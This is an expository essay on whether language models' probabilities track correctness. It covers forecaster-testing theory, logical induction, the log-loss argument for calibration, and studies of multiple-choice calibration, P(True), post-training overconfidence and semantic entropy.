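The test treats the weather record as a string of binary digits. The first part encodes a number, and the rest may encode its prime factors. The forecaster passes automatically unless the rest is the correct factorisation. If it is, the test multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the weather on those days, and the forecaster fails if the product is below a threshold such as 1%.

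For example, suppose the first part encodes 8,633. Its factors, 89 and 97, take up 14 binary digits. A forecaster who said 50% on each of those 14 days gave the correct factors a probability of only 1 in 16,384, and so fails. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails less than 1% of the time, because they fail only if something happens that they correctly rated below 1%.

If someone's method passes on every sequence, it must give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least 1%. One can then factor a number by putting it at the start of the record, drawing the remaining "weather" at random from the method's forecasts, and checking whether the resulting factors multiply to that number. This should take no more than about a hundred attempts. Nature can easily produce such records by choosing two large primes and multiplying them.

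To pass another of their tests, an ignorant forecaster must be able to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They also show that for any limit on the forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test and a single sequence on which every forecaster within that limit eventually fails the test.

These results show that a forecaster with realistic computing power can't pass every quick test on every sequence without knowledge of the weather. They don't prove that passing a strict test requires such knowledge, because a forecaster with unlimited computing power could still pass without it. Foster and Vohra conclude that when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test, one should be sceptical about how reliable its forecasts are.

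An ignorant forecaster is easier to expose when there is an expert to compare them with. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others forecast. If one of them knows the true probabilities, no method guarantees that an ignorant rival will pass. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when nobody knows the true probabilities, several ignorant forecasters can all pass a comparative test.

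### Prices for mathematical statements

Uncertainty about mathematics differs from uncertainty about the weather. The 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, and one can calculate it without observing anything. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow any uncertainty about it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. A claim can't be less probable than another claim that implies it, so a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

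*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to such claims. A market has a share for every mathematical statement, which pays $1 if the statement is true. The price of the share is the statement's probability. A separate program slowly publishes proofs. The traders are programs too, and include every trading strategy that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not qualify, since a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof came out.

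The algorithm sets prices as follows.

1. On day n, it runs the first n traders on a list of all of them, and caps how much each can lose.
2. It combines their orders into those of one large firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
3. It searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Such prices exist because every trader's orders must change gradually with the prices. At an exact solution, the firm buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm uses a close approximation, and the firm never gains more than $1 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm's profits would be unlimited too, so no trader can. This is the same method as defensive forecasting, with the firm in the role of the sceptic.

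The resulting prices are calibrated in the long run. This holds for any list of statements that a program can write out quickly, if each statement can be proved or disproved. If the price of the nth statement on day n is close to 80% infinitely often, then 80% of the statements with such prices are true in the long run, provided that the frequency of truth approaches a limit. More generally, under the same condition, the prices have no lasting bias on any infinite subset that a fast rule can select from the market's history. This is close to Dawid's standard, restricted to fast programs.

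The proviso is necessary because many statements can be true or false together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which the first statement is true if a particular far-off digit of π is even, the next ten are true if another digit is even, the next hundred depend on a third digit in the same way, and so on. A probability of 50% is reasonable for every statement, but each block, once complete, makes up about nine-tenths of the list so far, and its statements are all true or all false. The observed frequency of true statements therefore keeps swinging, and the probabilities look badly calibrated most of the time.

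Another example is a series of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, each digit too far out for any trader to calculate in time. If no fast program can find positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the prices of new claims approach 10 cents. If prices stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares that pay $1 only one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents each. A trader could gain as much by buying at 5 cents. When a proof settles a digit, the price of that claim goes to $0 or $1.

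Betting also makes the prices coherent. If a claim and its negation cost 90 cents together, a trader can buy both and be sure of a 10-cent profit. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability. They reflect some logical relations much sooner. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For large n, on day n, the prices of the three possible outputs for the nth input will add up to about $1, even if running the program on that input would take centuries.

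But these guarantees don't cover any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give no usable bound on how long the prices take to become reasonable, and they don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

In the limit, a logical inductor has an inferential understanding of arithmetic. It gives provably equivalent statements the same probability, makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and never gives a claim a higher probability than anything the claim implies. It also has a thin form of self-knowledge, since its estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate.

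But a trader can profit from a difference in price between a claim and its double negation without knowing what the claim means. The algorithm receives only facts of the form "statement 92,305 or statement 19,666 is true". It finds patterns by going through every fast program, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "sheer brute force", rather than by working out a theory as a mathematician might. These are reasons to doubt that the individual traders understand arithmetic, although the market as a whole could have an ability they lack.

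Grounding is harder to judge for numbers than for horses. The learner in Harnad's Chinese dictionary example has never encountered a horse, but nobody can see or touch the number 7. If the meaning of "7" consists entirely of its relations to other numbers, a system whose prices are consistent with those relations may have most of that meaning. If the meaning also depends on using numbers to count sheep or coins, the system lacks that part, because it has only processed formulas.

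## Why do a language model's word probabilities track correctness?

In a logical inductor's market, a badly calibrated price gives some trader a chance to profit, and the trading corrects the price. Similarly, when a language model's probabilities are badly calibrated, its score on its training text can be improved by adjusting them, and training consists of small changes that improve that score.

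The score is the log loss, which for each token equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, one it gave 50% adds 0.69, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6.

A model's average loss is lowest when the probability it gives a word matches how often that word actually comes next. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "twice" in 70% of texts. A model that gives "twice" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 90% it would be 0.76, because the loss is so large in the 30% of texts that continue differently.

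### The slope of the loss

A language model can't set each probability separately, because all its predictions depend on the same internal settings. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider the effect of adjusting many probabilities together. As before, p̂ is the model's distribution over strings, p is the distribution of the training text, and A is the set of strings whose probability under the model exceeds a threshold.

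1. Multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, and leave the other strings alone.
2. The probabilities now add up to 1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A). Divide them all by this total so that they add up to 1 again.
3. The division adds the logarithm of the total to the loss on every text. The multiplication subtracts ln s from the loss on texts in A, which make up a share p(A) of the data. So the average loss changes by ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A)) − p(A)·ln s.
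4. Differentiate this with respect to s and set s = 1, which corresponds to the model as it stands. The slope is p̂(A) − p(A).

The size of this slope is δ, the calibration gap. If the gap isn't zero, changing s slightly in the right direction will lower the loss. For example, suppose the model puts 80% of its probability on strings in A, but only 60% of the training texts are in A. The slope is 0.2, so the loss falls as s falls. It is lowest at s = 0.375, where the model puts exactly 60% of its probability on A.

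No step of the derivation depends on what the strings mean. The model's probabilities determine which strings are in A, and the rest is arithmetic. The same argument would apply if someone replaced every word in the training text with an arbitrary code number, or trained the model on weather records or DNA.

The derivation assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training continues until such adjustments stop helping. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a matching family would reduce its loss. For instance, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds every such improvement that is easy to learn. This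 is plausible, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible, but it isn't proved. They also have to assume it separately for each kind of question, since calibration over all the training text doesn't guarantee calibration on any one part of it.

Calibration is only part of what the log loss rewards. A model that gave each letter 25% on every four-option question would be calibrated, with a loss of 1.39 per question. To get a lower loss, it has to separate right letters from wrong ones. It might do this by recalling the relevant fact, by working out the answer, or by using a habit of test writers, such as making the correct option the longest. All three lower the loss, so we can't tell from a low loss which of them the model used.

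### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Word probabilities are easiest to compare with correctness on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. When a text includes a question and its answer, the letter is usually right, so predicting the text is nearly the same task as predicting the correct answer.

In the best-known early test, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and read off the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Yet across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of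 tests, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration. Large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a logic test that was hard for them.

The result depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A system can pick among listed answers just by comparing them, but to use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge each of the other answers false and infer that the last option is correct. These models did badly on this small test of inferential understanding.

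OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

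Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. Recent evidence therefore comes mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

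*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six of these on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It compared each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: calibration error | Chat: accuracy | Chat: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 7 points | 69% | 17 points |
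| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 6 points | 79% | 11 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 4 points | 73% | 24 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 4 points | 83% | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 6 points | 58% | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 10 points | 74% | 25 points |

The base models are fairly well calibrated, as expected from the log-loss argument. Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration here too: the larger Gemma base model is far more accurate than the smaller one but has a larger calibration error. Every model became more accurate but less calibrated after post-training, which often optimises something other than log loss. Calibration error rose by an average of 16 points, and the chat format accounts for only about 3 of them.

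Post-training may distort only the size of a model's probabilities, or it may also make them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired one post-trained model's calibration by raising its temperature to 2.5, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate. If a model gives two options 99% and 1%, this temperature changes them to 86% and 14%. The same temperature worked on three tests, so the model's probabilities must still have contained useful information about which answers were right.

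Such a repair may not work for many newer models. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined up to 20 open models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* and found that many post-trained ones put nearly all their probability on a single letter, whatever the question. They argue that no later correction can recover the lost information. They also warn that the expected calibration error can hide this failure if a model's near-constant confidence happens to match its accuracy.

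Müller and colleagues found that calibration varies among models trained to reason at length before answering. Magistral and gpt-oss settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options, and their probabilities stayed about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better. The difference depended on the developer rather than the size of the model, which suggests that training methods are responsible, though the training details aren't public.

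### Asking whether an answer is true

Letter probabilities are only available when a question comes with a list of options. To get a probability for any answer, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used P(True) to mean the probability the model gave to "True".

When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, particularly when the answers were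 short.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) on newer models, showing them each of the four answer options in turn. A system that gave every option 25% would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.188. Comparing the base models' Brier scores with that figure shows how well they separated correct options from incorrect ones.

| Forecaster | Picks the right letter | Calibration error of P(True) | Brier score of P(True) |
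|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 25% | 0 points | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), base | 49% | 2 points | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 (27B), base | 73% | 4 points | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), base | 74% | 3 points | 0.099 |

All three models look calibrated, but only Llama's P(True) separates true answers from false ones to any useful degree. The smaller Gemma model does no better than the constant forecast. The larger Gemma model picks the right letter 73% of the time, so it has information about the answers, but its P(True) reflects almost none of that information. Both formats test the same claims, so a system that judged claims by their meaning should rate them similarly in both. The larger Gemma model might have failed only because it didn't follow the question, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

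In the post-trained chat versions of the six models, the calibration error of P(True) ranged from 11 to 65 points. On average, P(True) was 16 points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, although the apparent source has no bearing on whether the answer is true. Müller and colleagues found that many models gave long scientific answers a P(True) near 100%, with no meaningful relation to correctness.

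### Popular answers and true answers

The log-loss argument is about how often something appears in text, so a calibrated model gives a popular misconception, such as the one about lightning, a probability that matches its frequency there. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and note that language models reproduce errors from their training text.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when true and false answers are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied frequencies would give the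 correct solution half of the combined probability.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 49%, and models of every size failed to favour it. Even larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave the correct solution less than half when the choice of error followed a pattern they could learn. But the models did favour the truth over one false rule of a different kind, so consistency isn't the whole explanation. Krestnikov had suspected that models favour the correct solution over random errors because random errors are harder to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not.

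These are small models of a narrow subject, but they suggest that scattered mistakes do less damage than shared ones. A simpler reason for this is that scattering makes each wrong answer rare. If half of all texts give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, a model that copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then the most probable one, even though the model does nothing to favor true answers.

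A model's word probabilities also depend on the kind of text. Kadavath and colleagues evaluated their large models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found them well calibrated when the prompt included the answer options. This is probably because people who publish a quiz with answers usually get the answers right, even on subjects that casual writers often get wrong. A model can be calibrated on both kinds of text by giving a misconception a high probability in casual writing and a low probability in a quiz.

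### One number with several uses

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model splits an answer's probability among its possible wordings. If asked who the first US president was, a model might give 50% to "George Washington", 30% to "Washington" and 20% to "It was George Washington". All its probability is on the right man, but its most likely wording has only 50%. Long answers make this worse, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A sentence of twenty tokens at 95% each has a probability of only 36%.

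In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that people use logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities, for purposes that require different numbers. They consider this a deeper problem than the variety of possible wordings, which one could address by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to complete a sentence about the next toss.

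| Purpose | Ideal probability of the word "heads" |
|---|---|
| Continue the text as a person would | The share of similar texts that say "heads" |
| Predict the toss as accurately as possible | 100% |
| Match the chance of heads | 70% |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 70% of tosses is right only 58% of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should therefore concentrate its probability on its best guess. Wagner and Abend conclude that such a model's logprobs are not supposed to match its accuracy, even though researchers compare the two and call the model overconfident.

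Copying text introduces its own distortions. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also consider a model that gives "Earth is flat" a probability of 10% because about that share of people believe it. This probability reflects how common the belief is rather than how likely it is to be true, and the model will state the minority view with full confidence in one conversation out of ten.

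Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer. This makes clear what the number refers to, but it has worked poorly so far. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the percentages stated by the six chat models had calibration errors of 41 to 71 points, worse than P(True) for every model. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but see this as a weakness of current models that better training could fix.

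One reply to their argument starts from a case they work out themselves. If a writer sees what happened and always reports it faithfully, the probability of the report equals the probability of the event. They think this seldom holds outside artificial examples, but answer keys, timetables and encyclopaedias come fairly close. Where text mostly reports facts, how often a statement appears is evidence about whether it is true.

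How closely a language model's word probabilities track correctness depends on why the model is uncertain. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on text and gives 70% to its preferred answer on each of 1,000 questions.

| What the texts are like | Share of preferred answers that are true |
|---|---|
| Every text is right, but the model has learned the answers imperfectly | 70% |
| On each question, 70% of texts are right and 30% share a mistake | 100% |
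| On each question, 70% of texts share a mistake and 30% are right | 0% |

In the first case, the texts match the model's answers on 700 questions and are always right, so a model calibrated to the text is also calibrated to the truth. In the other two cases, the 70% measures agreement among writers. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, which suggests that most of those questions are close to the first case. These results are weaker evidence about subjects on which writers disagree or repeat one another's mistakes.

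### How much computation calibration takes

In OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues write that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate". Their example is a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. The small model only has to recognise the language, which it could do from the spelling.

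The paper gives a more precise example, in which someone asks a model to decode an encrypted message without the key. If there are 1,000 equally likely messages, a model that gives each of them 0.1% is calibrated in the weak sense of having no gap δ, and this takes hardly any computation. Finding the right message would require breaking the code. The claim holds for this weak kind of calibration but not for every stricter kind, since passing some of Fortnow and Vohra's tests would itself require hard computations.

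Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that is calibrated and discriminates well with very little computation. It memorises every answer in its training text, and for a question it hasn't seen, it spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. It also answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text. Suppose someone asks it for the birthdays of 1,000 people, and its training text gave 800 of them, all correctly. It gives those 800 answers with 100% confidence and is always right. For each of the other 200, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, and a date chosen at random is right about once in 365 tries. The system is therefore calibrated, and its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly.

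This system is a lookup table with no inferential understanding. If it has memorised the answer to "When was Ada Lovelace born?", it will give that answer a probability of 100%, but if someone asks for "Ada Lovelace's date of birth", it will treat the question as new and guess.

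## Does agreement among sampled answers measure meaning?

A language model can express the same answer in different words. To account for this, one can ask it the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the size of the largest group as the model's confidence.

Suppose someone asks a weak model 50 times what the capital of France is. They set the temperature to 1, so the program picks each token with the probability the model gives it.

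| Group | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" (20), "It's Paris" (9), "The capital of France is Paris" (5) | 34 | 68% |
| Rome | "Rome" (8), "It's Rome" (3) | 11 | 22% |
| Berlin | "Berlin" (5) | 5 | 10% |

The most common wording makes up only 40% of the sampled answers, but the largest group makes up 68%. The procedure therefore takes "Paris" as the model's answer, with a confidence of 68%. The model is semantically calibrated if, across thousands of questions, about 68% of the answers with a confidence near 68% are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

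The confidence is only an estimate of the model's true probability. It is typically off by about 7 percentage points with 50 samples and about 15 with ten. It also depends on the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so if each answer were a single token, 68%, 22% and 10% would become 89%, 9% and 2%. The same model can therefore appear modestly confident in one study and overconfident in another. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* that choosing the temperature well is a simple and effective way to improve semantic calibration.

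### Semantic entropy

The idea of grouping answers by meaning became popular through a related measure. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, add up the probabilities of all the wordings s in a group c, and then calculate the entropy of the groups:

P(c | question) = sum of P(s | question) over the wordings s in c

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c | question) · ln P(c | question)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as probability spreads across different meanings. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

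Semantic entropy uses the shares of all the groups, while the confidence above uses only the largest. Two groups with 60% and 40% of the answers give an entropy of 0.67, while one group with 60% and four with 10% each give 1.23. But entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated as it stands. Researchers have mostly tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Kuhn and colleagues formed the groups using a small separate model trained to detect entailment, meaning that one sentence implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. They checked 300 answers by hand, and the small model was right on 93% of them for one dataset and 96% for the other. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.83 for a model with 30 billion parameters. Counting the groups did nearly as well, with 0.79. Ten answers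 to a question had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model got it wrong, and 1.9 when it got it right.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the wordings and 0.70 for P(True). The method was meant to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random choices made during sampling. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

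Sampled answers should vary more when a system is wrong, because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. A system that has stored the right answer repeats it, while a system that is guessing gives different answers. This explanation does not involve checking an answer against the world or against anything else the system has stored.

### When next-word training calibrates meanings

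Agreement can separate right answers from wrong ones well even if an answer given in 68% of samples doesn't have a 68% chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the two percentages match, and proposed a theory of why they might.

They start with a collapsing function B, which takes a question and an answer and returns one of a finite number of classes. For the question about France, B might send "Paris" and "It's Paris" to class 1 and "Rome" to class 2. The probability of a class is the total probability of all the answers that B sends to it. A model is "B-confidence-calibrated" if, for every p,

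P(the most probable class is the correct one | that class has probability p) = p.

B can be any function. If it groups answers by meaning, calibration with respect to B is semantic calibration. If it puts every answer in a single class, the model is trivially calibrated, because that class always has a probability of 100% and always contains the correct answer.

The theorem that links calibration to log loss applies to these classes too. Nakkiran and colleagues consider adjustments that multiply the probability of every answer in the largest class by some factor, which can differ between levels of confidence, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. A model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment lowers its average log loss on them. If a model gives its largest class 70% on questions where it is right 60% of the time, the best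 factor is 0.643, which lowers the class's probability to 60% and the average loss by 0.023 per question.

As in the derivation of δ, the proof uses the slope of the loss, which equals confidence minus accuracy at each level of confidence. The loss curve is bowl-shaped, so a point with zero slope must be the minimum. The theorem holds for every collapsing function, sensible or not.

The remaining question is why training would remove such errors. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make "Paris" answers less likely only by changing its token probabilities from the first token on. For example, a model might start its answer in one of three ways.

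| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will be Paris | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 30% | 100% | 25.7% |
| "It's" | 50% | 80% | 47.6% |
| "Rome" | 20% | 0% | 26.7% |

The old probability of a Paris answer is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 70%. Reducing it to 60% means multiplying each token's probability by 1 − g + 0.643g, where g is the figure in the third column, and then rescaling. This calculation is easy but requires g, so the model needs a running estimate of which class its answer will end up in, starting before it has written anything. The model can forecast what it will write without knowing which answer is true.

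The full argument has three steps, with different degrees of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict the class of its own answer, these adjustments are easy for it to learn | Partly proved: the adjusted model would be only slightly more complex, but training might still not find it |
| If an adjustment is easy to learn and lowers the loss, training has already made it | An assumption, though a theorem from 2024 covers a related case |
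| If no adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved, in both directions |

The theory concerns only the most probable class. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the shares of all the other classes to be calibrated too, because there would be too many possible adjustments for a model to learn. They also note that a model can be calibrated on both trivia and maths only if it can distinguish the two kinds of question, which should be easy because they look quite different.

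### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly from competitions), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA (chosen to be hard for GPT-4o). They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for the maths problems only, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

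Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. A base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. In the multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues, larger models were better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement for semantic calibration.

A small model that gets few SimpleQA questions right can be calibrated because its sampled answers scatter, so even its largest groups of matching answers are small. But if its confidence varies and matches its accuracy at each level, it must also have some discrimination, meaning that its answers scatter more on questions it is more likely to get wrong.

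Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the theory's central condition. They attached a small trainable add-on to each of five base models and trained it to output the model's distribution of final answers immediately after a GSM8K problem. Repeating this for all three answer styles gave 15 cases. Where the add-on learned the distribution accurately, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration was poor there too. Because the add-on only had to imitate the model, this test predicts, without using the correct answers, where a model will be calibrated.

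Fifteen cases from one family of models and one dataset are modest support. A third factor, such as the difficulty of the reasoning, could also produce the correlation by making both tasks harder. Still, the theory's prediction about chain of thought was risky, because most people would expect chain of thought to help.

### What post-training and chain of thought change

The argument applies only to models trained with log loss or a similar measure that rewards accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one further trained to imitate example answers, and one also given preference training, which uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The imitation-trained version, which was trained with log loss, remained fairly well calibrated, but the version with preference training was badly miscalibrated.

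Preference training rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the better and worse answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that the standard method puts no ceiling on this gap. A model can always lower its loss on a pair by widening the gap further, whereas log loss penalises probabilities higher than the event's frequency. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers has a similar effect, because a model gets the most reward by always giving its best guess. In maths tests, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were overconfident before such training and became more so during it.

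Imitation may also do damage. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas in the 2025 version they blamed reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues tracked a Llama model through post-training and found that imitation first narrowed the range of likely first tokens, and preference training then widened the gaps between them. When they removed the chat format from three post-trained models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so the format doesn't explain all of the damage.

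Chain of thought breaks calibration in a different way. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Suppose 20 of 50 chains of reasoning end in 72 and the other 30 end in various wrong answers. The confidence in 72 is only 40%, yet the most common answer is almost always right. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the difficulty of the maths doesn't explain the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems.

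These results show that calibration and competence are separate. A model loses its calibration when it reasons, because reasoning lets it solve problems it couldn't solve immediately. If semantic calibration were a sign of understanding, we would have to conclude that a model understands arithmetic better when it answers immediately than when it works the answer out.

Chain of thought can also improve calibration. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a post-trained model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model's calibration error fell from 30 to 22 points when it reasoned first. It was heavily overconfident without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy without raising the agreement among its sampled answers.

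### Who supplies the meaning?

In all these experiments, something other than the answering model decided which answers meant the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used the small entailment model, and Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Nakkiran and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-14B, extract a short answer from each answer written in sentences. Qwen3-14B also judged whether two answers to a factual question agreed. For most of the maths answers, a program compared the final numbers or formulas.

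The result depends on how the judge groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for a launch date, sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The judge put these in different groups, so the model looked uncertain even though it had the right year.

On one reading, then, all the meaning comes from the judge. We could replace the model with a box of 100 paper slips for each question. In every box, 70 slips give the same answer in various wordings, and that answer is right for 70% of the questions. Someone draws slips at random, and a judge who understands English sorts them by meaning. The boxes are semantically calibrated, but nobody would say they understand the slips. For maths problems, even the judge needs no understanding, since comparing two numbers is enough.

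The theory suggests another reading, because it explains calibration by the model's ability to anticipate the class of its answer, whatever wording it then uses. A box of slips has no such ability. If the theory is right, a calibrated base model treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer before choosing between them. The experiments with sentences fit this. Nakkiran and colleagues deliberately varied the sentence structure of the examples in some prompts, and the base models remained about as well calibrated as when they answered in a phrase.

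This would be a small part of inferential understanding, since it covers different wordings of an answer but not negation or implication. It might not require meaning at all, because most ways of answering "Paris" contain the word "Paris", and a model that anticipated only this word would pass the same test. The add-on experiment doesn't show whether meaning is required, since the answers to GSM8K problems are numbers. A better test would use answers that share a meaning but no keyword, such as "a dozen" and "12", or share a keyword but differ in meaning, such as "Paris" and "anywhere but Paris".

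The theorem's generality also counts against the more generous reading. If a model can predict the first letter of the name it will give, the theory implies that it should be calibrated for groups based on first letters. Meaning has no special role in the theory. Calibration depends on whether the model can predict the groups, and it often can when they are based on meaning.

The results also bear on self-knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that language models are better than people had thought at knowing what they don't know, but "just don't know they know what they don't know". They mean that the information is spread over many answers, and a person has to collect it. In the add-on experiment, a model learned to report its distribution of answers without producing them first. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could predict its answers better than an outside model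 could, which it would have to do to show privileged access.

### Answers that are wrong every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its confidence is 100% and its semantic entropy is zero, just as they would be if the answer were right. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors, which may come from misconceptions in the training text or from faulty reasoning that the model repeats.

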